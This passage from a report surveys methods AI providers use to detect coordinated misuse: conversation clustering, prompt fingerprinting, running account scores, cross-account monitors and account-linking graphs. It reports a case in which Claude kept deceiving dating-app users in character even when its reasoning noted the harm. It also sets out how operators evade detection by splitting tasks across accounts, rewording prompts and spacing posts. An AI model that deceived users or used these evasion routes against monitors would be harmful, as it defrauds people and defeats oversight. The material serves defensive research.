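Better evidence of discovery comes from Clio, a system that Anthropic made public in December 2024. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wanted to learn how people used Claude without having staff read their conversations. A model first notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as the language and the task. Clio then turns the task descriptions into embeddings and groups them with *k-means*, an algorithm that starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each description to the nearest one. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

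Another model writes a title and a short summary for each group, based on a sample from it. Analysts can browse the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio reconstructed the true categories with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that summarizes each conversation is instructed to leave out private details, and so is the model that summarizes each group. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the group summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final summaries contained private information.

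A minimum group size would also hide many misuse campaigns, because Clio would discard a group formed by one operator with three accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off both the minimum size and the final check. It can also trace the results back to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff can see these results.

*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's blog post published with the paper, describes a network of many automated accounts that the company found with Clio in late September 2024. The accounts used similar prompt structures to generate spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also revealed a set of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a search for matching text would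 have missed several of the schemes that Clio grouped together.

Clio is much less useful against a small campaign. If Anthropic ran it on a random 1% of conversations, the sample would contain about four of the 400 bakery letters, and k-means would probably put them in a large group of honest business letters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify rare behaviour or prove that a kind of abuse isn't happening. At the time, Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups, and staff reviewed suspicious groups first.

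Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) that Clio's view across many users complements hierarchical summarization, which usually covers one user at a time.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In the spring of 2026, three outside research groups used it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic left business and API customers out of this pilot, so it covered little of the traffic in which an operator's software sends the prompts. The studies examined ordinary use, but when the tool reveals violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

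The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, a weakness that matters for abuse detection. A researcher writes each question, such as what kind of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The researchers couldn't check the categories because they had no access to the conversations.

Other researchers have questioned whether Clio's layers protect privacy well enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of them. Auditors from Imperial College London later failed to re-identify any users in the pilot's data, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out their kind of attack.

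*Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with a formal guarantee of *differential privacy*, meaning the results barely change if any one person's data is left out. This suits published statistics, but an abuse team needs to single out particular accounts.

### Traces of the prompt in the output

A social platform or a bank sees only the messages, so it can't compare prompts. It might still be able to tell that two messages came from the same instructions. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* to help companies find out whether somebody had copied their system prompt.

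For each of eight tasks, researchers wrote an original system prompt, a paraphrase to stand in for the stolen copy, and an unrelated prompt from the same field. They collected 288,000 responses from four model families. For each question, they used embeddings to measure how much closer the original prompt's answers were to the copy's than to the unrelated prompt's.

The results are given as *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose three true matches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-matches score 0.6 and 0.3. The true match scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

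| Test by Chen and colleagues | AUC |
| --- | ---: |
| Original and copy on the same model, average | 0.876 |
| Original and copy on different models, average | 0.725 |
| Copy completely reworded, on Claude, lowest of six tasks | 0.889 |
| One short-answer task, on Claude | 0.978 |
| The same task after a small change of style | 0.547 |

In the short-answer task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a small change of style left almost nothing to detect, since a brief answer contains little besides its style. The same change made no real difference on a test of general knowledge, where the AUC stayed at about 0.86. Chen and colleagues advise against using the method on opponents who know about it. They also describe it as a way to verify a suspicion, because the investigator has to put the same questions to both systems, which a mail service that holds one letter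 to each of 400 bakeries can't do.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses ordinary conversations, which are closer to what a platform would have. Its program scores how likely it is that two conversations came from the same model and hidden prompt. On prompts outside its training data, it reached an AUC of 0.77 from a single pair of conversations and 0.94 from 50 conversations per agent. Counting shared words reached only 0.59. When another model rewrote every reply, the program's AUC fell by 0.10.

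The researchers also tested it on real chats with suspected scammers, where the task was to determine whether two chats came from the same account. It scored 0.96, partly because some scammers sent the same messages to several people. With the repeated messages removed, it scored 0.81, which is the more relevant number when AI generates a new message for each target.

With 50 conversations per agent, White and colleagues' program could find 76% of the true matches while wrongly matching 7.3% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, a platform that compared one scam bot with 10,000 unrelated bots would get about 730 false matches. These results are good enough to support an existing suspicion but too weak for a wide search.

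### Honest businesses use templates too

Most repetition in a provider's logs is innocent. A dental practice might have a model write its appointment reminders, using a 200-word prompt with an eight-word field for the patient. Its prompts would have a similarity score of 0.90, the same as the bakery operator's. A high score is therefore good evidence that software is sending the prompts, but very little evidence of abuse.

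In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) cleaned WildChat, a large collection of real chats, and found conversations from different users that had the same first or last 50 characters. They inspected these by hand and found that most came from automated bots. They did not report that the bots were doing anything harmful.

The Kenyan case is harder because the operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. A detector built on that template would flag both the political tweets and the shopping tweets. The operator also disguised the advertising as tweets by ordinary people, but a provider might reasonably treat covert advertising less severely than covert politics, and it couldn't distinguish the two by the template alone.

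The objection is weaker where the rules forbid the coordination itself. Anthropic doesn't generally ban people for a single piece of explicit content. When Clio found the role-play accounts, Anthropic removed them because they were coordinated, so an identical prompt structure across many accounts was direct evidence of the offence.

Finding a template also saves a lot of work, even if the template proves nothing by itself, because a reviewer can judge the instructions once instead of reading 400 letters. Operators are sometimes frank in their instructions. The Kenyan operator asked for fake spontaneity, and the UAE-linked operator wrote down the mission. The bakery operator might reveal less and only tell the model to write as a trademark agent. The reviewer would then know that someone is writing to 400 bakeries, but not whether the fee is real.

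### When the operator varies the prompts

An operator can also have a model reword the instructions for every target. Comparing three-word shingles works poorly on reworded text because each changed word in the middle of a text alters three shingles. Twenty scattered changes to a 200-word prompt reduce its similarity to the original from 1 to 138/258, or 0.53. If every third word changes, no shingles match, although two-thirds of the words are still the same.

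Measures of meaning are more reliable, because the operator still wants the same thing from the model. Clio groups descriptions of the task, which rewording a prompt shouldn't change much. In Chen and colleagues' tests, completely rewording the system prompt did little to hide the copy. Jiang and colleagues found that models produced some identical passages in response to paraphrases of the same question.

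However, a looser measure also matches more honest customers. A search by meaning will group real trademark agents with the bakery operator, which a search by wording usually avoids.

The output format may be harder to vary than the wording. The French agency's software expected articles in a particular structure, so every prompt had to ask for that structure somehow. An operator could write software that accepts several formats, but this takes more effort than paraphrasing a prompt.

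Pham and colleagues tested rewording more directly in a study of privacy. Some customers reach AI models through services that remove their names and network addresses, and the study examined whether a provider could still recognise them from their prompts. The researchers used embeddings to compare new, anonymous conversations with older ones by known users. They set the threshold for a match so that at most 10% of people with no earlier conversations on record were wrongly matched to somebody. They then correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people who used coding agents, but for only about 10% of ordinary chat users. Tools that rewrote the prompts to hide personal details and writing style made little difference.

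The coding-agent result comes from only about 30 people, and recognising one conversation counted as a success. Still, someone running a campaign probably resembles a programmer on a long project more than a casual chat user, since both return to the same task many times. Pham and colleagues present their findings as a warning to ordinary customers. A provider that can recognise a scammer's reworded prompts can use the same method to recognise people who paid to stay anonymous.

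## Adding up weak evidence within one account

In the dating-app campaign described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the individual exchanges looked ordinary. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude chatted with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or some 500 per persona. Users had a message quota and bought refills with in-app coins. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls.

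Claude stayed in character in nearly all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app. The deception was in what the studio told its users and charged them for, neither of which was visible in any exchange. In a few of the sampled exchanges, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its reply stayed in character.

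Anthropic banned the accounts, which included many throwaway organisations and some of the studio employees' accounts. Most came through Chinese proxy networks, which resell access to people in places Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic says its general enforcement against account abuse often disrupts such accounts, so it could have banned some of them without knowing about the dating apps. It doesn't fully explain how it first found the network.

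### Scoring one exchange

A classifier gives each exchange a score, for example from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The provider chooses a threshold and flags or blocks anything above it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with a classifier that judges the output in the context of the conversation, because attackers can disguise an output so that it looks harmless by itself. To save computing power, the newer system runs its more demanding check only on content that a less demanding one has flagged.

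Such classifiers can work very well when the harm is in the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a general-purpose language model given the text detected 72.7%.

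The bakery operator's prompts contain no harmful passage, so any threshold low enough to flag them will also flag a real trademark agent's prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A reviewer can't tell which from one click, but might be able to after seeing ten thousand clicks on advertisements.

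Some evidence appears only when an investigator looks at the whole account. OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer whose openly malicious requests were refused, but who obtained pieces of code that were harmless on their own. The developer kept returning to the same code across conversations, which suggested a continuing project rather than occasional testing.

Classifiers do better when they can see a whole conversation. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including many in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these from harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.95. They were bad at identifying when a conversation became harmful, but that matters more for stopping an agent in time than for deciding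 whether to ban an account. However, if an operator starts a new conversation for every bakery, a monitor that reads whole conversations still sees only one letter at a time.

### A running score for each account

*Stateful detection* keeps information about an account from one exchange to the next, so that evidence too weak to act on can accumulate. A simple version keeps a running score and updates it after every exchange. The usual amount to add is the *log-likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the classifier's result would be on a campaign account and on an ordinary one. After *n* exchanges the score is

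$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{campaign})}{P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary})}$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the result for exchange *i*, either flagged or not flagged. A positive score is evidence of a campaign.

Suppose a classifier flags 3% of a campaign's exchanges and 1% of ordinary ones (invented numbers). A flag is three times as likely on a campaign account, so it adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the account's score. An unflagged exchange subtracts about 0.02, because 97% of campaign exchanges and 99% of ordinary ones go unflagged. About 54 unflagged exchanges cancel one flag.

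After 2,000 exchanges, a campaign account will have about 60 flags and an ordinary account about 20. These counts typically vary by about 8 and 4, respectively, so they rarely overlap. A threshold of 40 flags, or a score of about 3.9, catches over 99% of campaign accounts and wrongly includes about 1 in 20,000 ordinary ones. A classifier that is nearly useless on one exchange can therefore distinguish the accounts very well over many exchanges, although a provider with millions of ordinary accounts would still get many false alarms.

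The score is better than a count of flags because accounts differ in size. An ordinary account with 4,000 exchanges will also have about 40 flags, but its score will be about −37.

Adding up results across an account doesn't help if the individual exchanges contain no evidence. If the classifier flags 1% of both malicious and legitimate exchanges, each result adds no evidence, and the total is still zero after 2.36 million exchanges. The dating app exchanges may have contained a little evidence, since the model's reasoning occasionally mentioned the harm. A provider could count such mentions, but Anthropic doesn't say that it did.

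### Why real accounts are harder

The formula assumes that exchanges are independent once we know what kind of account it is, so the result for one doesn't help predict the result for the next. This is a poor assumption when an operator or an honest business uses a template. If a classifier wrongly flags one appointment reminder from a dental practice, it will probably flag the others too.

Suppose exchanges come in batches of ten that are so similar that the classifier flags either all of them or none. The 2,000 exchanges then amount to only 200 independent results, and an account needs just four flagged batches to reach 40 flags. About 14% of ordinary accounts would reach that total, compared with 1 in 20,000 before. The share of campaign accounts caught would also fall, to about 85%. The provider can use the methods for finding near-duplicates to count each group of similar exchanges as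 one, but it will then have much less evidence to add up.

Legitimate accounts also differ. The 1% flag rate is an average, and a security company, a novelist who writes about con men or a real trademark agent may be well above it. If one in 100 ordinary accounts has a flag rate of 3%, the threshold will catch nearly all of those accounts. The false-positive rate will then be about 1%, or 200 times the calculated rate.

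Such differences can be large. At the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues' classifier flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. These figures are for sessions, not accounts, but a provider that serves both security researchers and ordinary programmers should expect a similar gap. It could compare each account with those of similar customers. But it would often have to rely on customers' own descriptions of their businesses, and the bakery operator would claim to be a trademark agent.

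A long honest history can hide a change in behaviour. In the example, an ordinary account's score falls by about 92 over 10,000 exchanges. If a criminal then takes over the account, the campaign will need about 7,000 exchanges just to bring the score back to zero. This is realistic because Anthropic reports that proxy services often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies. One solution is to reset the score to zero whenever it goes negative, but this makes honest accounts more likely to reach the threshold by chance.

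### Tasks split into harmless-looking pieces

A running score works well against an operator who makes the same kind of request many times, like the bakery scammer. Other operators need many different things from the model, and they split the task so that each piece looks harmless. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free Claude accounts to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator later split the work across smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no session revealed the full purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

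Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this problem in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They needed questions that a safety-trained model would refuse and a weak model couldn't answer, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to split them. They generated thousands of candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions about biology, along with some about cybersecurity. A weak model without safeguards divided each question into parts, put the parts to a stronger model, and worked out an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused. The weak model got about half of them right by splitting them and putting the parts to GPT-5.

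The researchers then tried to detect the split questions. For comparison, they used parts of similar biology questions that models normally answer. They simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts and, for each user, kept a buffer of up to 30 prompts that looked most suspicious. They ran a classifier on the buffer to assess the user as a whole.

| Classifier | AUC without history | AUC with the buffer |
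| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 after training on split questions | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Prompt history helped the larger model much more, probably because it was better at relating the prompts to each other. A buffer kept the most suspicious prompts, because a detector that used only the latest ones would miss harmful prompts followed by many harmless ones. But even with the buffer, a large number of harmless prompts significantly raised the false-positive rate.

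*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues against reducing a user's history to a single score. A harmless-looking login page becomes suspicious only when the same user also obtains the other parts of a phishing kit, so a detector can't know in advance which pieces to remember. The paper's system instead keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components an attack requires, such as a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads the outputs and ticks off the components they contain. The system flags the user once they have collected a certain share of the list.

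Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, which mixed simulated attacks with real ChatGPT conversations and failed attempts. Judging each session by itself caught 44.6% of the attacks. A detector that read a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%, and Magnet, which uses a checklist, caught 75.0%. Nearly all of the improvement came from using the history. The last two results are too close for a test of this size to show that the checklist is better than the buffer.

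The difference was clearer when they filled the history with copies of one session's messages. With 25 copies, the detector with the 20-message buffer caught 43% of the attacks, down from 59%, because the copies pushed other evidence out of the buffer. Magnet's figure fell from 73% to 66%. With fewer copies, the results went up and down without a clear trend, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

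Magnet ticks each component only once, so repeated copies don't raise the count. This also means that 400 bakery letters count the same as one, although the volume is the best evidence against that operator. Because Magnet never removes a tick, a web developer who builds login pages, writes email templates and sets up hosting for different clients may eventually complete the phishing list. Magnet also can't recognise an attack that the experts haven't listed. A provider would therefore need something like the running score to detect repeated requests and something like the checklist to detect divided tasks.

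### One campaign, many accounts

All of these methods need the evidence to be in one account. Suppose the operator in the earlier example spreads the 2,000 exchanges over 100 accounts, with 20 exchanges in each. A campaign account can now expect 0.6 flags and an ordinary account of the same size 0.2. No threshold separates them:

| Flags needed | Campaign accounts caught | Ordinary accounts caught |
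| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 46% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 100 accounts still have about 60 flags between them. If the provider could work out that the accounts belong together, it could add up their scores and recover the original result. With a threshold of three flags per account, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of them, which would give investigators a place to start. But they would have to find that account among the false alarms and then connect it to the others.

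Brown and Sabbaghi's team acknowledged that a determined operator could evade their defence by using several accounts. But they argued that new accounts take money and effort to set up, particularly if each requires a different payment method or proof of identity, and that switching between accounts may create anomalies a provider can detect. They also cited an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted partly by banning accounts, even though the attackers had split their work into plausible requests. However, they noted that Anthropic hadn't said how the attackers distributed the work among accounts. They suggested that providers make disposable accounts harder to obtain.

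Anthropic's 2026 report weakens the argument from cost. The Iranian operator had free accounts in 16 organisations. Proxy services create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and Anthropic found one pool of nearly 5,000 used to copy Claude's capabilities. The argument about anomalies is stronger, because general enforcement against account abuse often catches proxy accounts like those the dating apps used. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a provider that can't link an operator's accounts needs evidence beyond the requests, such as reliable proof of identity.

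*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to combine evidence without knowing which accounts belong together. It first gives each request a suspicion score, then uses embeddings to cluster it with similar requests from other accounts. When a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they look like parts of one attack.

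The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks that an AI system had divided among several accounts, and hid these attacks in harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
| ---: | --- | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
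| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Six people who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. They found that varying the vocabulary could spread an attack across neighbouring clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several clusters. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught many ordinary *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt in different accounts.

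The bakery letters would be harder, because embeddings group the operator with honest trademark agents. That cluster could collect enough moderately suspicious requests to trigger a review even if there were no campaign. Real traffic is also likely to have a much higher proportion of harmless conversations than the test. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor could still catch 85% of the attacks, but only by refusing 4.3% of the harmless conversations.

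## Linking accounts run by one operator

*Account linking* means inferring that several accounts belong to one operator. It lets a provider combine evidence that is too weak to notice in any single account, as in the example of a campaign spread over 100 accounts. Researchers usually represent the accounts as a *graph*, in which each point is an account and each line, or *edge*, joins two accounts that have something in common, such as a payment card, a device, a network address, a burst of sign-ups or a habit of acting at the same moments. Each edge is weighted by the strength of the evidence, and a group of accounts joined by strong edges may belong to one operator.

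### How much a shared detail proves

Nearly all pairs of accounts have different owners, so linking two accounts requires very strong evidence. The invented provider has a million accounts, including 100 campaigns of ten accounts each. Each campaign contains 45 pairs of accounts, so 4,500 pairs share a malicious operator. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the odds against a random pair belonging to the same campaign are about 111 million to 1.

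Suppose 30% of same-campaign pairs share a network address in a given week, but only 1 in 100,000 unrelated pairs do. The provider would find 1,350 campaign pairs, along with about 5 million unrelated pairs from offices, universities and VPNs (services that send many people's traffic through the same addresses). Suppose also that half of same-campaign pairs share a payment card, compared with 1 in 10 million unrelated pairs. If the two signals were independent, requiring both would leave 675 campaign pairs and probably no more than one or two unrelated ones.

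A shared network and a shared payment card are not independent evidence that one operator runs several accounts, because colleagues often share both an office network and a company card. A provider that treats the two signals as independent will mistake many ordinary companies for single operators.

The provider also has to turn edges into groups of accounts. The simplest rule puts two accounts in the same group if any chain of edges connects them, but a single bad edge can then merge two groups. If the bakery operator and a dental practice once used the same VPN address, all of their accounts end up in one group.

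### Groups that act together

Social networks and mail services worked on this problem before AI companies did. Facebook had trouble with people who inflated the number of Likes on a Page, often for money. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) flags a group of at least *n* users if they all liked the same *m* Pages and the group's Likes for each Page fell within a short window. The windows for different Pages can be months apart, so an operator can't avoid detection by waiting between jobs.

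CopyCatch starts from a random Like. It shifts the time windows to include as many matching users as possible, then swaps Pages in and out to cover more of those users' Likes, and repeats both steps until neither improves the result. A user can miss a few of the Pages and still count as part of the group.

Facebook kept its real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues gave an example with limits of 20 users, five Pages and a window of one week. An operator with 1,000 accounts who uses as many as possible on each Page in turn can use all of them on the first four Pages. On every Page after that, the operator can use only 19 accounts a week without exposing the group, even after buying another thousand.

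Facebook staff examined 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught and confirmed that the Likes in all 22 were illegitimate, but only five of the groups came from fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the rest from malware, stolen passwords and trickery. Somebody controls the accounts in such a group together, but the accounts may belong to victims.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to other kinds of activity with a system called SynchroTrap. SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and a *constraint*, something the operator can't easily vary. The constraint may be a network address, because addresses cost money, or a target, because a customer has paid for followers on one account. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen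 within, for example, an hour of each other.

SynchroTrap then computes the Jaccard similarity of two accounts, counting matched actions instead of shared shingles. If two accounts each upload ten photos from the same address and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67. The system joins accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats large connected groups as campaigns.

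In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than 2 million accounts. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts in each of five kinds of activity. Facebook's other methods had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts, although two of the five activities had no earlier method to compare. The sample checks measured precision, but nobody knew how many campaigns SynchroTrap had missed. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that operators could try to hide by spreading their actions over more time or more addresses, but argued that this would cost more and earn less.

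*EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) uses even less information, only a record of which account was active from which address. It joins two accounts with an edge weighted by the number of addresses they share, and ignores accounts that used fewer addresses than a set minimum.

EvilCohort finds groups with the *Louvain method*. Each account starts in its own group. The program moves an account into a neighbour's group if this raises the *modularity*, a measure of how much more edge weight lies inside groups than would be expected by chance. When no move raises it further, the program treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. A weak link between two dense groups usually isn't enough to merge them, so this method is less likely to combine separate groups by mistake than following chains of edges.

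The researchers tested the system on one day of email from 21 million webmail accounts, of which about 170,000 were known to send a lot of spam.

| Minimum addresses per account | Accounts flagged | Known spam accounts among them | Share of flagged accounts that were probably legitimate |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2 | 135,602 | 94,874 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 51,868 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 16,626 | 1.7% |
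| 65 | 1,331 | 1,247 | 0% |

Grouping made a large difference. Without it, 32% of the accounts flagged for being used from at least ten addresses would have been legitimate. The researchers judged the results fairly leniently, counting a whole group as malicious if 10% of its accounts were known spammers. With the minimum set at ten, EvilCohort flagged about 1.2 million accounts over five months. It could not catch the 66,509 known spam accounts that used only one address.

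Stringhini and colleagues also suggested testing whether a group of accounts is automated by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of different browser descriptions to IP addresses. Ordinary people tend to use one browser in each place, so the result is close to 0. If 200 addresses all report the same browser, the result is about −5.3, which suggests that the same program is running at every address. Malware that keeps changing its browser description gives a positive number.

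Operators can also try to hide a group of accounts behind honest-looking activity. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, presents an algorithm designed to withstand this. In a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion edges, the algorithm found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing they used services that sell followers.

Unique text doesn't weaken any of these signals, but small campaigns are a problem for an AI provider. Facebook kept only SynchroTrap groups of more than 200 accounts, because almost every account in those was malicious. EvilCohort's malicious groups averaged 370 or more accounts, and its false positives averaged nine. A group of a few dozen accounts generating text for one operator would be closer in size to those false positives than to the malicious groups.

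### Account history against text

A provider can also look at the kinds of accounts in a group. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two classifiers for recognising automated Twitter accounts. One used 24 features of the account, such as its age, its number of followers and whether its owner had filled in the profile. The other used 12 features of the text, including its length and the number of links and hashtags. The data covered 2,432 accounts, 43% of them bots.

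| Test | AUC from text | AUC from account history |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Original accounts, average of five rounds | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| Separate test set, text unchanged | 0.842 | 0.981 |
| Bots' links, hashtags and capitals adjusted to look human | 0.785 | 0.981 |
| Bots' text features replaced with values from human accounts | 0.466 | 0.981 |

In the hardest test, the text classifier did slightly worse than guessing. Even before the rewriting, adding text to account history raised the AUC only from 0.977 to 0.981. Account age was the most useful single feature, because the bot accounts were on average more than two years newer than the human accounts.

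Katyal changed only the text, so the classifier that ignores text was bound to stay at 0.981. The text classifier was very simple, and a language model that read the posts might have done better.

The dataset is a bigger concern. It is small and consists of English-language accounts collected in 2017 and 2018. About 46% of the human accounts were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. Twitter didn't sell verification then, so the classifier was distinguishing bots from many unusually prominent people. An ordinary person who joined last month would be much harder to tell from a bot.

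Katyal simulated the rewriting without a language model. The study also leaves out operators who buy old accounts or steal real ones, both of which would defeat a test based on account age. A sudden change might still reveal these accounts, for instance if one posted about a hobby for six years and then posted political messages for six weeks. An AI provider has no follower counts, but it has an account's age and payment history and can look for the same kind of sudden change.

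### Campaigns that reword and wait

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) fills one of these gaps, because a language model wrote its test campaigns. The researchers collected about a million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels. Each invented channel imitated a real channel's voice and published ten ordinary posts a day, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

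Most of their detectors count the pairs of matching messages between two channels and adjust for how much each channel publishes:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

Here *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of matching pairs, and *n<sub>i</sub>* and *n<sub>j</sub>* are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. Two busy news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches get an edge weight of 0.05, while two campaign channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches get 0.2. Without this adjustment, the busy news channels looked more suspicious than the campaigns because they all covered the same events.

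| What the detector looks for | Campaign it catches | AUC | What the operator changes | AUC afterwards |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- | ---: |
| Identical text | All channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Synchronised posts | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vaguer story | 0.87–0.94 |

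A fourth detector, which looked for shared links, worked perfectly, but only when the posts carried a common link. Rewording, waiting and leaving out the link took the operator almost no effort. Comparing the posts' meaning was much more robust and worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

Despite the AUC of 0.94 in the last row, an analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found on average one campaign channel. In the hardest campaign, where each channel retold the story in its own voice, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but none of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies were the most likely to look coordinated.

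The researchers also built a simulation of Telegram in which a language model played the ordinary channels too. Every detector failed in the simulation, and the AUC fell to about 0.6 even for a loud campaign that the meaning-based detector had caught perfectly in real data. This was partly because the campaign channels published more ordinary posts, but mainly because the simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style, so they scored about 40 times higher for coordination than real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the real internet could become more like the simulation as more honest people write with language models.

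Some of the simulated channels also repeated the campaign's story in their own words. The detectors flagged several of these channels, so a campaign's audience may look like part of the campaign.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, later published in *Science*), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect operators to use such swarms. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue common goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Coordination detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a swarm could evade them by giving each persona its own slang and posting rhythm.

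Schroeder and colleagues still recommend constant monitoring for unusual patterns of coordination, but they expect operators to train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. They therefore want detection to make campaigns riskier and more expensive, but don't expect it to stop them all.

Much of this is a forecast. The Telegram experiment supports the part about wording and timing, since both were easy to disguise. But disguised personas were still easy to catch if they pushed the same story four times a day. A swarm has to spread its message, and the more often its members post it, the more they resemble one another.

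An AI provider may be able to connect personas that look independent on a social network if their operator runs them through the same model accounts.

### Cases from an AI provider

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to evade limits and detection. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to prompt Claude for invented Bengali-language news that favoured the Awami League, then out of power. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator.

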